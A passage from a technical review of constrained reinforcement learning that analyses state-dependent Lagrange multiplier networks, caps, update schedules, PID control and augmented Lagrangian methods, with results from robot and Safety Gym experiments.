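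They then compared a single multiplier with a state-dependent one on the four-legged robot, at a required speed of 0.5 m/s. With the single multiplier, the robot alternated between moving too slowly at low power and too fast at high power, though these swings eventually died out. With the state-dependent multiplier, the robot stayed closer to the required speed and used slightly less power, and the multipliers were generally lower. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier network also oscillated strongly. The bounded objective may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but their tasks and algorithms differed in many other ways.

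The state-dependent multiplier also did better than fixed penalty weights, even when the baseline's reward was clipped so that the robot gained nothing by exceeding the target speed. At a target of 0.5 m/s, the robot exceeded the target by 0.05 m/s with a power penalty of 143 watts, compared with 0.13 m/s and at least 251 watts for the best fixed weights. The advantage was smaller at low speeds, and at 0.1 m/s one fixed weight used less power (104 watts against 127) while missing the target by only 0.01 m/s. With a single set of networks for all speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the state-dependent multiplier was just as accurate at 0.5 m/s but needed 361 watts.

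In the last experiment, a real robot arm had to move a cube to a target position while keeping the cube visible to a camera 95% of the time, with obstacles blocking part of the view. Training began with all the weight on visibility, and the arm met the visibility requirement after about 200 training steps. It began learning to reach the target only after that, which took until about step 2,500. By then, the average weight on visibility had fallen to about 20%, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.25. The arm had learned to move around the obstacles and turn its wrist so that the cube faced the camera.

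None of these experiments removed only the normalization, only the limits or only the high starting value, so they show that the combination works on these tasks but not how much each part contributes.

### What happens at states that reach the cap

At λ(s) = 100, reward makes up about 1% of the weight in the policy's objective. This is appropriate in an infeasible state, but the multiplier can also reach the cap in a feasible state, for example because the critic overestimates the cost there. The policy then learns almost nothing about reward in that state. If the objective is normalized, the reward gradient becomes about a hundred times smaller. Without normalization, it keeps its size, but the cost gradient is so much larger that it dominates the update.

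A cap also removes information from the multiplier. Ma and colleagues treated multipliers above 2 as a sign of infeasibility, and a cap of 2 or less would rule out this test. A higher cap allows the test but still removes the differences between multipliers that would exceed the cap. In an earlier example, a feasible state with a slowly learning policy had a multiplier of 500 and an infeasible state had one of 100. A cap of 50 would give both states a multiplier of 50.

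A cap gives all truly infeasible states the same multiplier, which may be an advantage. Without a cap, the multiplier of such a state depends on how long it has been in training and how often the state was sampled, as well as on the size of the violation. With equal multipliers, the policy reduces violations in these states in proportion to how often the states occur. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) relies on this equal weighting. It trains a danger index φ(s) together with the policy, and requires the index to fall by a set amount at every step until it is no longer positive. Where no action can achieve this, it clips the multiplier to λ_max. At the optimum, the constraint part of the Lagrangian then equals λ_max times the average violation over those states, and training can lower it by adjusting φ so that more states have a safe action.

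## Slowing the multiplier down

A cap limits how large the multiplier λ can become, but λ can still oscillate below the cap because it changes again before the policy and the critics have responded to its previous change. Three ways to slow λ down are to lower its learning rate, update it only once every m training steps, or keep it fixed at first and start training it later.

### A lower rate or a longer interval

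Over a long run, dividing the multiplier's learning rate by m moves λ by about the same amount as updating it only every m steps. With the lower rate, λ changes a little at every step, so the policy and the critics have to keep following a moving target. Updating at intervals keeps λ constant for m steps, which lets the policy and the critics catch up, so the next update uses an estimate that is nearly up to date.

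In the earlier model with a lagging critic, the policy's learning rate was 1, the curvature of the reward was 0.2, and the critic's rate was 0.1. The highest stable multiplier rate was 0.06, so training diverged at η_λ = 0.08. Training is stable at the same rate if λ changes only every 50 steps. By each update, the policy has settled at a violation equal to the error in λ divided by 0.2, and the critic's estimate is off by only about 1%. The update therefore removes 0.08/0.2, or 40%, of the error, and λ approaches its correct value without oscillating. Updating λ at every step with a rate 50 times smaller, η_λ = 0.0016, is also stable. Both methods remove roughly two thirds of the error in 100 steps.

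The step size can still be too large when the interval is long. Where the reward is nearly flat, with a curvature of 0.02, the policy settles at a violation 50 times as large as the error in λ. At η_λ = 0.08, the update then changes λ by four times the error, which leaves an error three times as large in the opposite direction. A longer interval doesn't help, because the policy has already settled.

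Lowering the multiplier's learning rate adds less noise to λ than updating it once every m steps. Over m steps, the lower rate averages the violations from m batches, while the single update uses only one batch. If the batches are independent, the random error in λ is √m times as large with the single update, or about 3.5 times for m = 12. Taking several small steps on fresh batches at the end of each interval reduces this error.

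In rarely sampled states, updating the multiplier less often has almost the same effect as lowering its learning rate. If a state makes up one in a thousand of the samples, the policy and critic hardly change there in 50 steps, so they can't catch up between multiplier updates.

Because Adam rescales gradients, scaling the multiplier's loss by 0.1 has almost no effect. Slowing the multiplier down requires a lower learning rate or a longer interval between its updates.

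### A theorem about three speeds

Convergence proofs for this kind of training rely on timescale separation, which Deb and Bhatnagar (2021), in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, explain as an imitation of nested loops. An exact method would train the critics to convergence for every policy, and the policy to convergence for every multiplier. Running all the updates at once with very different step sizes has a similar effect, because the policy barely changes while the critics adjust to it. In constrained problems, the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest.

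Yu and colleagues prove such a theorem for a multiplier network in their method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). At update k, the step sizes are β₁(k) for the critics, β₂(k) for the policy and β₃(k) for the multiplier network. They must satisfy

Σ βᵢ(k) = ∞ and Σ βᵢ(k)² < ∞ for i = 1, 2, 3

β₂(k)/β₁(k) → 0 and β₃(k)/β₂(k) → 0

The infinite sum keeps the steps large enough to reach a distant solution. The finite sum of squares makes them shrink fast enough for random errors to die out. The last two conditions separate the speeds.

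The step sizes k^(−0.6), k^(−0.8) and k^(−1), for example, meet all these conditions, but they separate slowly. After a million updates, they are about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, so the multiplier's step size is still only 16 times smaller than the policy's.

The theorem also needs several assumptions about the problem and the networks:

- The sets of states and actions are finite, and rewards and constraint values are bounded.
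- Some policy meets the constraint at every feasible starting state.
- The outputs of the networks change smoothly with their weights.
- The projection step described earlier keeps the weights of the policy and the multiplier network in a bounded set.

The second assumption is called "strict feasibility", but the printed condition also admits a policy that is exactly at the limit everywhere. Strict feasibility normally requires some slack, which is what allows a multiplier to fall.

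Under these conditions, the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal one. The proof treats the networks in order from fastest to slowest. For a fixed policy, each critic update multiplies the error by at most the discount factor, so the critics converge to the true values. For a fixed multiplier, the policy then descends the Lagrangian, with a critic error that vanishes over time. Finally, the multiplier network ascends the Lagrangian as though the policy had reached its optimum for the current multipliers.

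The argument about the critics is sound for values stored in a table, but a neural network's error doesn't have to shrink at every update. The assumptions also conflict, because the theorem requires a finite set of actions, while the policy's update uses the gradient of the critics with respect to the action, which only makes sense for continuous actions.

The best policy may also jump as the multiplier changes. Deb and Bhatnagar's general conditions exclude this case. They require that, for given values of the slower variables, each faster variable has a single stable end point, which changes gradually as the slower ones do. The earlier choice between two ways of braking does not meet this requirement, because the violation under the best policy jumps from 1 to −1 at λ = 0.4. No multiplier gives a violation of zero, so λ keeps crossing 0.4 and the policy keeps switching.

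Slowing the multiplier makes these swings smaller but doesn't end them. If the policy needs 100 steps to switch from soft to hard braking, λ overshoots 0.4 by about 1 at a learning rate of 0.01, and by about 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.001. A policy that chooses its actions at random can settle between soft and hard braking. If it brakes softly half the time, its expected cost equals the limit. FAC, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, encourages this by rewarding the policy for acting randomly.

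Methods with more networks need more speeds. RESPO, by Ganai and colleagues, also estimates the probability p(s) that a violation is unavoidable, so it needs four speeds. The critics are the fastest, followed by the policy, then p(s), then the multiplier. If each is ten times slower than the one before, the multiplier is a thousand times slower than the critics, compared with a hundred times in a method with three speeds.

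### Published schedules

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues describe how their experiments depart from the theorem. The states and actions are continuous, and it is an open question whether neural networks are in general smooth enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also requires step sizes that add up to infinity, which is impossible in a finite run, so they aim only to keep the critics' learning rate above the policy's, and the policy's above the multiplier's. The policy samples its actions during training, to explore, and takes its mean action only in tests. Their experiments also use Adam, while the theorem covers plain gradient steps.

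The table compares the schedules of several algorithms. An arrow means the learning rate falls linearly during training. The last column compares the multiplier's speed with the policy's by multiplying each learning rate by the number of updates per training step.

| Algorithm | Critic rate | Policy rate and interval | Multiplier rate and interval | Multiplier speed ÷ policy speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
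| FAC, speed-limit tasks | 8 × 10⁻⁵ → 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ → 10⁻⁶, every 2 steps | 5 × 10⁻⁵ → 5 × 10⁻⁶, every 6 steps | 0.56 → 1.7 |
| FAC, obstacle tasks | 8 × 10⁻⁵ → 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ → 10⁻⁶, every 4 steps | 5 × 10⁻⁵ → 5 × 10⁻⁶, every 12 steps | 0.56 → 1.7 |
| Safe set actor-critic | 8 × 10⁻⁵ → 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ → 10⁻⁶, every 3 steps | 5 × 10⁻⁵ → 5 × 10⁻⁶, every 12 steps | 0.42 → 1.25 |
| RCRL with a replay buffer | 10⁻⁴ → 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ → 10⁻⁶, every 4 steps | 6 × 10⁻⁷ → 10⁻⁷, every 12 steps | 0.01 → 0.033 |
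| RCRL, on-policy | 3 × 10⁻⁴ → 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ → 0 | 10⁻⁴ → 0 | 0.33, with equally many updates |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴, every step | 10⁻⁵, 5 steps in every 200 | 0.0025 |

The theorem requires the ratio in the last column to fall towards zero, but it doesn't in any of these schedules. In the first four rows, the ratio triples because the policy's rate falls further than the multiplier's. In FAC, the multiplier ends up moving faster than the policy, but if both rates fall over the whole run, the ratio is about 0.6 halfway through and passes 1 only in the last 5% of training. The multiplier network is therefore somewhat slower than the policy for most of the run, but not nearly slow enough to treat the policy as settled.

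*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces the safe set actor-critic. The text assumes that the multiplier's rate is much lower than the policy's and describes delayed updates as a practical way to achieve this, though the printed formula reverses the order. The algorithm reached zero violations on four Safety Gym tasks, even with a ratio of 0.42 or more. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that the cost network only predicts how a danger index will change over the next step. That change depends on the state and action but not on the policy's later behaviour, so the prediction stays correct when the policy changes, and the multiplier doesn't need to change slowly to let the critic catch up.

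The learning rates control how far the weights move, but λ can move much further. Yu and colleagues used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for a baseline with a single scalar multiplier, 500 times the starting rate of their multiplier network. With Adam, a scalar moves by roughly its learning rate at each step, while a network's output can move further because many weights change at once. If the 256 units of the last hidden layer each have an output of 0.5, moving all their outgoing weights by 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the same direction changes the network's raw output by about 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, and changes in the earlier layers add to this. A rate that works for a scalar can therefore be far too high for a network.

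Zhang and colleagues use the largest gap between the two speeds, a ratio of 1 to 400. They delay the multiplier's update because it relies on a nearly converged policy, and they take five small steps each time to follow the target smoothly. Their ratio may not suit plain gradient ascent, which oscillated more than their update rule in the comparison described earlier. A long interval alone therefore doesn't seem to remove the instability.

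### Starting late

Ma and colleagues combine the delayed updates with a late start. They begin training the multiplier network only once the cost value gets close to the limit. (Their sentence has "until" instead of "once", which seems to be a slip.)

Early in training, the policy still violates limits that it will later learn to meet. In an earlier example, these violations drove a feasible state's multiplier to 500. If the multiplier's training starts late, λ stays at its starting value until then, typically about 0.69 for a new network with a softplus output, so there is no excess to undo later. In the braking example, this fixed penalty would already teach the policy to meet the limit, since it exceeds the 0.4 needed.

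Starting the multiplier's training late works less well if the initial penalty is too weak, because the policy first learns to ignore the danger and has to unlearn this later. If the policy's cost never comes close to the limit, the multiplier never starts training, so it makes sense to set a step by which its training begins regardless.

The critic's estimate is also a poor trigger at the start of training. A new cost critic outputs values near zero, so with a limit of 10, as in FAC's obstacle tasks, its estimate may rise toward the limit simply because the critic is still learning. The measured cost of recent episodes is a more reliable trigger.

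### What FAC achieved with these measures

The first tests set a speed limit of 1.5 for three simulated walking robots. FAC earned the highest average return on all three and kept the average speed below the limit. The margin was small on one robot (1,318 against 1,303 for the next best method) and larger on the other two. On the two-legged walker, FAC's average speed was 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.23 across runs, so some runs may have exceeded the limit.

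The second set of tests used two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10% dangerous actions. Besides TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, the comparison included constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update instead of learning a multiplier. Each cell gives the average return, the share of dangerous actions, and how many of the 100 test episodes exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Pressing buttons | Driving to a goal |
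|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 / 6.4% / 3 | 7.5 / 6.1% / 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 / 10.5% / 52 | 12.5 / 12.3% / 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 / 11.1% / 66 | 11.0 / 9.8% / 47 |
| CPO | 25.7 / 13.2% / 73 | 18.6 / 16.7% / 77 |

FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes than the other methods but earned the lowest return on both tasks, about a third lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on the goal task. A limit at every state normally pushes the average below the limit, so an average of 6% isn't surprising. But multipliers that rose too far and fell slowly would have the same effect, and these results don't show which explanation is correct.

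Ma and colleagues write that the delayed updates and the late start "significantly improve the stability" of training, but they report no ablation of either measure. The comparison with the other algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of these measures, because FAC also differs from those algorithms in its state-wise constraint and its replay buffer, which could each account for much of the result.

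### The cost of a slow multiplier

Slowing the multiplier prolongs the violations that it is supposed to correct. In the model without a critic, each step adds η_λ times the violation to λ. To get from a starting value λ₀ to the correct value b, the violations therefore have to add up to

(b − λ₀)/η_λ

with slack counting as negative. The rate can change how the violations are spread over time, but their sum depends only on this formula, provided that λ never hits zero on the way.

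The table applies this to the earlier example, with η_θ = 1, a = 0.2, b = 1 and λ₀ = 0. The settling time is the number of steps the slowest-decaying part of the error takes to shrink by about 63%.

| η_λ | Settling time | Highest violation | Violation below 0.5 from step | Sum of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.7 | 45 | 100 |
| 0.0025 | 75 | 4.4 | 183 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 195 | 4.7 | 459 | 1,000 |

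Cutting η_λ from 0.01 to 0.0025 lengthens the settling time from about 10 steps to about 75 and quadruples the sum of the violations. It brings no benefit here, because λ doesn't overshoot at 0.01 either. Even with the lagging critic from the earlier model, each swing at 0.01 is only about 2% as large as the one before. It therefore makes sense to lower the rate only until the swings die out quickly. A multiplier network has one rate for all states, so that rate has to be low enough for the least stable ones.

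Starting the multiplier at λ₀ = 0.69 instead of 0 lowers the sum of violations from 400 to about 124 when its learning rate is 0.0025. If the starting value is too high, the policy is too cautious for a while.

The extra violations only use up computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot they may be collisions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is meant to be safe after training has converged, and that it causes more violations early on because it explores the boundary of the feasible states instead of staying well inside it.

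A slower multiplier also takes longer to come back down after rising too far. Suppose a state's multiplier is 5 but should be zero, and the slack is 0.1. At an effective rate of 0.01, the multiplier needs 5,000 updates to fall to zero, and at 0.0025 it needs 20,000. If it updates only once every 12 training steps, 20,000 updates take 240,000 steps. The policy may be needlessly cautious in this state for most of that time.

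Learning rates that fall during training add to the problem. In FAC's schedule, the multiplier's learning rate falls to a tenth of its starting value, and the last tenth of the run contributes only 2.6% of the sum of its learning rates. A multiplier that is too high at that point will probably stay too high. The training curves also flatten towards the end whether or not the multipliers are correct. With the theorem's step size of 1/k, the steps between update one million and update two million add up to only 0.69, so a slack of 0.1 lowers a scalar multiplier by 0.07 in that time.

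If the multiplier λ falls faster than it rises, noise in the estimated violation pushes it below its correct value. For example, when the policy is exactly at the limit and the estimates are +1 and −1 equally often, a multiplier that falls twice as fast as it rises keeps drifting downwards until the policy violates the constraint.

None of the three procedures stops the multiplier at an infeasible state from growing without limit. At a quarter of the learning rate, a multiplier that would have reached 500 after 100,000 updates reaches 125 and keeps growing. The procedures also don't separate neighbouring states. In the example with the infeasible state A and its safe neighbour B, a lower rate shrinks the increases at both states by the same factor, so B still gets an unnecessary penalty, but later.

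## Replacing plain gradient ascent with another update rule

Updating the multiplier more slowly reduces its overshoot but prolongs the violations. Both problems occur because dual ascent responds only to the sum of past violations, so the penalty is low while a new violation builds up and still high after it ends. Other update rules also respond to the current violation. Most were designed for a single scalar multiplier, and only some of their parts work with a multiplier network.

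### PID control

Control engineers call a rule that responds to accumulated error *integral control*. A PID controller adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its recent change. Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier as

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero. D is the increase in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is ordinary dual ascent at rate K_I.

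Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 32 to 35, and I is 50. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, so λ is 1.8. If the cost then drops to 25, the first and third terms become zero and λ falls to 0.5 at once. Dual ascent would give λ = 0.5 in both cases.

In the earlier two-variable model without a critic, the proportional term raises the friction from a to a + K_P. With a = 0.2 and η_λ = 0.04, a gain of K_P = 0.2 is just enough to stop the oscillation. The violation peaks at 1.84 instead of 2.73, and λ no longer overshoots. The term also supplies friction where the reward has no curvature. With a lagging critic, the highest stable multiplier rate becomes

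(a + K_P)(η_θ a + η_c)

which is 0.12 instead of 0.06 for the values used before.

The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores falling costs, so it never slows an improvement.

Stooke and colleagues tested these terms with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, total violations during training fell on all four tasks for every integral gain below 0.1. On the hardest navigation task for the four-legged robot, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise, and returns stayed relatively high over a wide range of gains. On a button-pressing task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

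These controllers needed a lot of smoothing. Each multiplier update followed 13,312 simulated steps. The proportional term used a moving average that kept 95% of its old value at each update, and the derivative term compared costs 15 updates apart.

### Does PID control beat gradient ascent?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues first compared automatic multipliers with fixed ones in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). On each of four navigation tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, using ten random seeds. The best value differed between tasks, and returns dropped when λ was higher. Updating λ by gradient ascent matched the best fixed value on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two, although training on one of these had not fully converged. The automatic multiplier let the policy pursue reward first and then corrected its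 violations, whereas a fixed multiplier made the policy cautious from the start.

They then used six seeds to compare gradient ascent with a PI controller, which has no derivative term. The returns are the best each method achieved within the cost limit, and the violations are the share of steps over the limit after training first reached it.

| Task | Return, gradient ascent | Return, PI control | Violations, gradient ascent | Violations, PI control |
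|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | Never reached the limit | 47.3% | – |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PI multiplier was smoother on every task, but the policy did better on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and may just move the instability elsewhere.

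However, they tested only one PI setting, with both gains at 10⁻⁴. At that setting, a cost of 50 against a limit of 25 makes the proportional term 0.0025, and the integral gain is 350 times smaller than the rate of 0.035 used for gradient ascent. Stooke and colleagues used gains at least 250 times as large, even after adjusting for their dividing costs by ten. The multiplier may therefore have been smoother only because it changed more slowly, which could also explain the failure on Goal1. The experiment shows that PID control can fail when badly tuned, but it provides little evidence about how a well-tuned controller would perform.

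A March 2026 revision includes a preliminary test with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. On Circle1, with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds, SAC had a worse trade-off between return and cost than PPO. So results from PPO may not carry over to multiplier networks, which researchers often train with algorithms like SAC.

### What a network can use from PID control

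A scalar PID controller has to store the sum of past violations and some earlier costs. When every state has its own multiplier, both become functions of the state.

The running sum I(s) would need a network, trained by adding the latest violation to its output at each sampled state. This is the same as training the multiplier network with plain dual ascent, so errors would still spread through the shared weights.

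The derivative term would need the violation at the same state some updates ago. The car almost never returns to exactly the same speed and distance, so the algorithm would have to keep old copies of the policy and the cost critic to estimate that earlier violation. It would then subtract one uncertain estimate from another. If each can be wrong by 0.1, a true change of 0.05 can't be distinguished from error. Smoothing poses a similar problem, because a moving average for every state would need another network.

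Only the proportional term needs no memory. The cost critic can supply the current g(s) at any state, so the policy's loss can weight the cost by λ(s) + K_P g(s).

### Penalizing the square of the violation

The *augmented Lagrangian* method, which dates from 1969, arrives at the same weight by a different route. It adds the square of the violation to the policy's loss:

−v(s) + λ(s) g(s) + (ρ/2) g(s)²

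The derivative of the last two terms with respect to g(s) is λ(s) + ρg(s), so the penalty factor ρ acts as K_P. Stooke and colleagues criticize the quadratic penalty for adding ρg times the curvature of the constraint to the friction matrix. But their own matrix contains λ times that curvature, and their λ includes K_P g, so the two methods follow the same equations when K_P = ρ.

For a safety limit, the weight must not become negative, or the policy would gain from raising the cost. The method therefore uses

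max(0, λ(s) + ρg(s))

With λ(s) = 2 and ρ = 5, the weight is 4.5 at a violation of 0.5, 2 at the limit, and 1.5 at a slack of 0.1. Once the slack reaches 0.4, the weight is 0, even though λ(s) is still 2.

*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined this penalty with PPO and a scalar multiplier. On seven of eight tasks, including one tie, the resulting method, APPO, had the highest return among the methods that met the cost limit. On the task where a simple robot drives to a goal, its return was 23.6, compared with 16.2 for a plain Lagrangian method and 11.3 for PID control. The confidence intervals were often wide, for example 2.2 ± 2.4 on the hardest task.

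The penalty depends on the critic even more directly than the multiplier does. In the example above, an estimated slack of 0.4 turns off the penalty immediately, even if the true cost is over the limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues examined such errors in a version of SAC with a scalar multiplier in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They measured the true cost by running the policy for 100 episodes and found that the critic severely underestimated it. They point out that reward estimates can be useful as long as they rank the actions correctly, whereas the multiplier compares the cost estimate with a fixed threshold. A small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold and move λ in the wrong direction.

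The CAL method trains several cost critics with different starting weights and uses the mean of their estimates plus k standard deviations. If three critics estimate 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.16. With k = 0.5 the combined estimate is 0.88, and with k = 2 it is 1.13, which exceeds a limit of 1. CAL also adds the quadratic penalty, without which performance oscillated severely. A larger penalty factor reduced the oscillations but slowed the growth in reward. With k = 0, violations increased, and on two tasks the final policy didn't meet the limit.

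Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL's payments were more than twice those of the next best method, and 17.3% of its results violated the constraint, compared with at least 19.5% for the other methods.

The ensemble also works with state-wise multipliers, but it can make the multiplier too high at safe states. Suppose the true cost is zero and the tolerance is 0.1. If the critics' estimates average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined estimate at k = 0.5 is 0.15. This is above the tolerance, so the multiplier keeps rising until the critics' estimates move closer together. The ensemble also takes more computation. CAL adds to this by performing many network updates for each new piece of data, according to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained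 Optimistic Exploration* (2026).

### The quadratic penalty in ALaM

The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), by Zhang and colleagues, applies this approach to a separate multiplier for every state. It adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss, trains the multiplier network by regression onto a dual target, and includes a rule for raising ρ. They combine ALaM with SAC and call the result SAC-ALaM.

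The penalty suits a multiplier network because it adds the most friction where the cost is most sensitive to the policy. In the earlier model, a state with sensitivity k has an effective multiplier rate of k² η_λ. With the penalty, the stability condition becomes

(a + ρk²)(η_θ a + η_c) > k² η_λ

The extra friction grows by the same factor k² as the multiplier rate. The penalty also brings the highest stable rates of the four kinds of state in the earlier table closer together. Without it, these rates ranged from 0.0006 to 0.06, a factor of 100. With ρ = 1, they range from 0.031 to 0.36, a factor of about 12.

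The penalty can also turn negative curvature positive. In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, the curvature at the solution was about −1.15. The penalty adds ρ times the squared slope of the constraint. The squared slope there is 0.75, so any ρ above about 1.54 makes the total curvature positive.

It also helps when the best action switches abruptly. In the braking example, the policy preferred soft braking below λ = 0.4 and hard braking above it. If p is the probability of soft braking, the expected violation is 2p − 1. With a quadratic penalty on this expectation, the best policy satisfies

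2p − 1 = (0.4 − λ)/ρ

as long as the result lies between −1 and 1. With ρ = 1, p is 0.55 at λ = 0.3 and 0.45 at λ = 0.5, so a small change in λ no longer flips the policy. This works only if the algorithm averages the cost over the policy's actions before squaring it. SAC-ALaM does so with five sampled actions per state, taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates for each action.

A very large ρ makes the policy's update unstable. Plain gradient steps are stable only if η_θ(a + ρk²) stays below 2, where η_θ is the policy's learning rate. At a state with k = 3 and a = 0.2, setting ρ = 5 gives a total curvature a + ρk² of 45.2, so η_θ must stay below about 0.044.

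### The dual target

After the policy has adjusted, the augmented Lagrangian method replaces the multiplier with the weight that the policy just used:

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρg(s))

If the policy has fully settled, this step can't overshoot in the model. At k = 1, the policy stops where the violation equals the error in λ divided by a + ρ. Adding ρ times that violation to λ multiplies the error by a/(a + ρ), so the error shrinks without changing sign. In the earlier example with a = 0.02 and a multiplier step of 0.08, plain ascent tripled the error and reversed its sign, while an augmented step with ρ = 0.08 reduces the error to a fifth of its size.

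A table could store the new value for each state. ALaM instead trains the network to reduce the average of

(λ(s) − λ_target(s))²

over a batch. The target counts as a constant during differentiation, which programmers call a *stop-gradient*. The network takes five such steps after every 200 policy updates.

### Is regression different from dual ascent?

Zhang and colleagues argue that regression makes the network follow the correct multiplier function, which plain ascent on the weights does not. The gradient of the squared error is

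2(λ(s) − λ_target(s)) ∇λ(s)

If the target is positive, λ(s) − λ_target(s) equals −ρg(s) before the first step, so the gradient is −2ρg(s)∇λ(s). The first descent step therefore moves the weights along g(s)∇λ(s), as dual ascent does, but with a learning rate 2ρ times as large. The overlap K between states spreads errors in the same way.

If the target stays fixed, regression can differ from plain gradient ascent after the first step. The earlier example illustrates this. The infeasible state A had a violation of 1, its safe neighbour B had a slack of 0.2, and K was 0.8 between them. Here ρ = 1, both multipliers start at zero, and each step has an effective size of 0.1.

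| Update rule | After 5 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dual ascent | A = 0.42, B = 0.30 | A = 8.4, B = 6.0 |
| Regression, new target at every step | A = 0.45, B = 0.34 | A = 8.4, B = 6.0 |
| Regression, new target every 5 steps | A = 0.36, B = 0.27 | A = 6.2, B = 4.0 |
| Regression, one target for all 100 steps | A = 0.36, B = 0.27 | A = 0.93, B = 0.07 |

When the target stays fixed, B first rises because of A, but later steps pull it back towards its own target of zero. This takes many steps because the network has to learn to separate two states that it treats as similar. Five steps are too few, so part of the error remains in B each time the target changes.

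Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether the target stays fixed between gradient steps. Their theory fixes it at the multiplier from the previous iteration. In the printed loss, however, the target depends on the network's current weights, and the pseudocode repeats the gradient step five times without saving an earlier copy, so taken literally, the target moves at every step. Their remark that several small steps give a precise approximation suggests a fixed target.

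Park and Van Hentenryck (2022), in *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization*, had already trained a network on such targets outside reinforcement learning, and they do specify this detail. One network outputs solutions to optimization problems, such as scheduling power generation, and a second outputs the multipliers for each problem. Before training the second network, they make a frozen copy of it, which supplies the old multipliers in the target throughout the inner loop. The solution network also stays frozen during this loop.

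They report negligible constraint violations and solutions close to those of a conventional augmented Lagrangian solver. But their problems come from a fixed dataset, and they can calculate each violation exactly. A multiplier network in reinforcement learning has neither advantage, though it could still use a frozen copy, which takes little memory.

The other difference from plain ascent is the limit at zero, which applies even if the target moves. Suppose λ(s) = 0.1, ρ = 5 and the slack is 0.1. The target is zero, so the regression error is 0.1. Without the limit, it would be ρ times the slack, or 0.5. The limit therefore makes the downward push five times weaker, and the push vanishes as λ(s) reaches zero. This reduces forgetting, because states whose multipliers are already zero stop pulling down the multipliers of dangerous states elsewhere. But it also means that a safe state does less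 to counteract increases from a dangerous neighbour.

### Raising the penalty factor

After each multiplier update, ALaM calculates

v = √(average of max(g(s), −λ(s)/ρ)²)

The quantity v measures both constraint violations and multipliers that stay positive when their constraints have slack. If v exceeds 1/ρ, ρ grows by 1%, up to a maximum of 5, and it never decreases. Starting from 1, ρ would need 162 increases, or 32,400 policy updates, to reach the maximum.

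Infeasible states can drive ρ to its maximum whatever the policy does. If 1% of the states in a batch each have a violation of 14 and the rest contribute nothing, v is 1.4, which exceeds 1/ρ for every ρ above about 0.71.

The maximum also doesn't limit how large the multiplier can grow. With ρ = 5 and a violation of 14, the penalty immediately adds 70 to the weight on cost, and each new target is 70 above the current multiplier. In infeasible states, λ(s) therefore still needs a cap, and so does the total weight if the penalty is too large.

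### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any limit point of the policies is globally optimal. The key step is an inequality. For any optimal multiplier function λ*, iteration k satisfies

‖λₖ₊₁ − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λₖ − λ*‖² − ‖λₖ₊₁ − λₖ‖²

where the norm combines the squared differences over all states. Every update that changes the multipliers therefore brings them closer to every optimal solution, which rules out growing oscillations.

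The convergence is *weak*, meaning that weighted averages of the multipliers over states converge. The multiplier at an individual state need not.

The theorem also requires several conditions that training doesn't meet:

- **Convexity.** The expected reward must be concave in the policy and the violation convex. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right. The average of these two safe policies drives straight into it, so the violation isn't convex. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual way around this problem is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.
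- **Exact optimization.** Each iteration must find the best policy for the current multipliers, whereas the algorithm takes 200 gradient steps.
- **Exact function approximation.** The network must reach the dual target at every state. This assumption removes the interference between states, which is the problem that distinguishes a network from a table.
- **A finite optimal multiplier.** The inequality compares the multipliers with λ*, so λ* has to exist. At infeasible states, raising the multiplier always increases the dual objective, and no optimum exists. The same is true of Boero and colleagues' example in which the whole multiplier sits at a single point, because no square-integrable function can represent it.

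The theorem thus supports the augmented update in an idealized problem with separate multipliers. It gives no guarantee for the network.

### Experiments with ALaM

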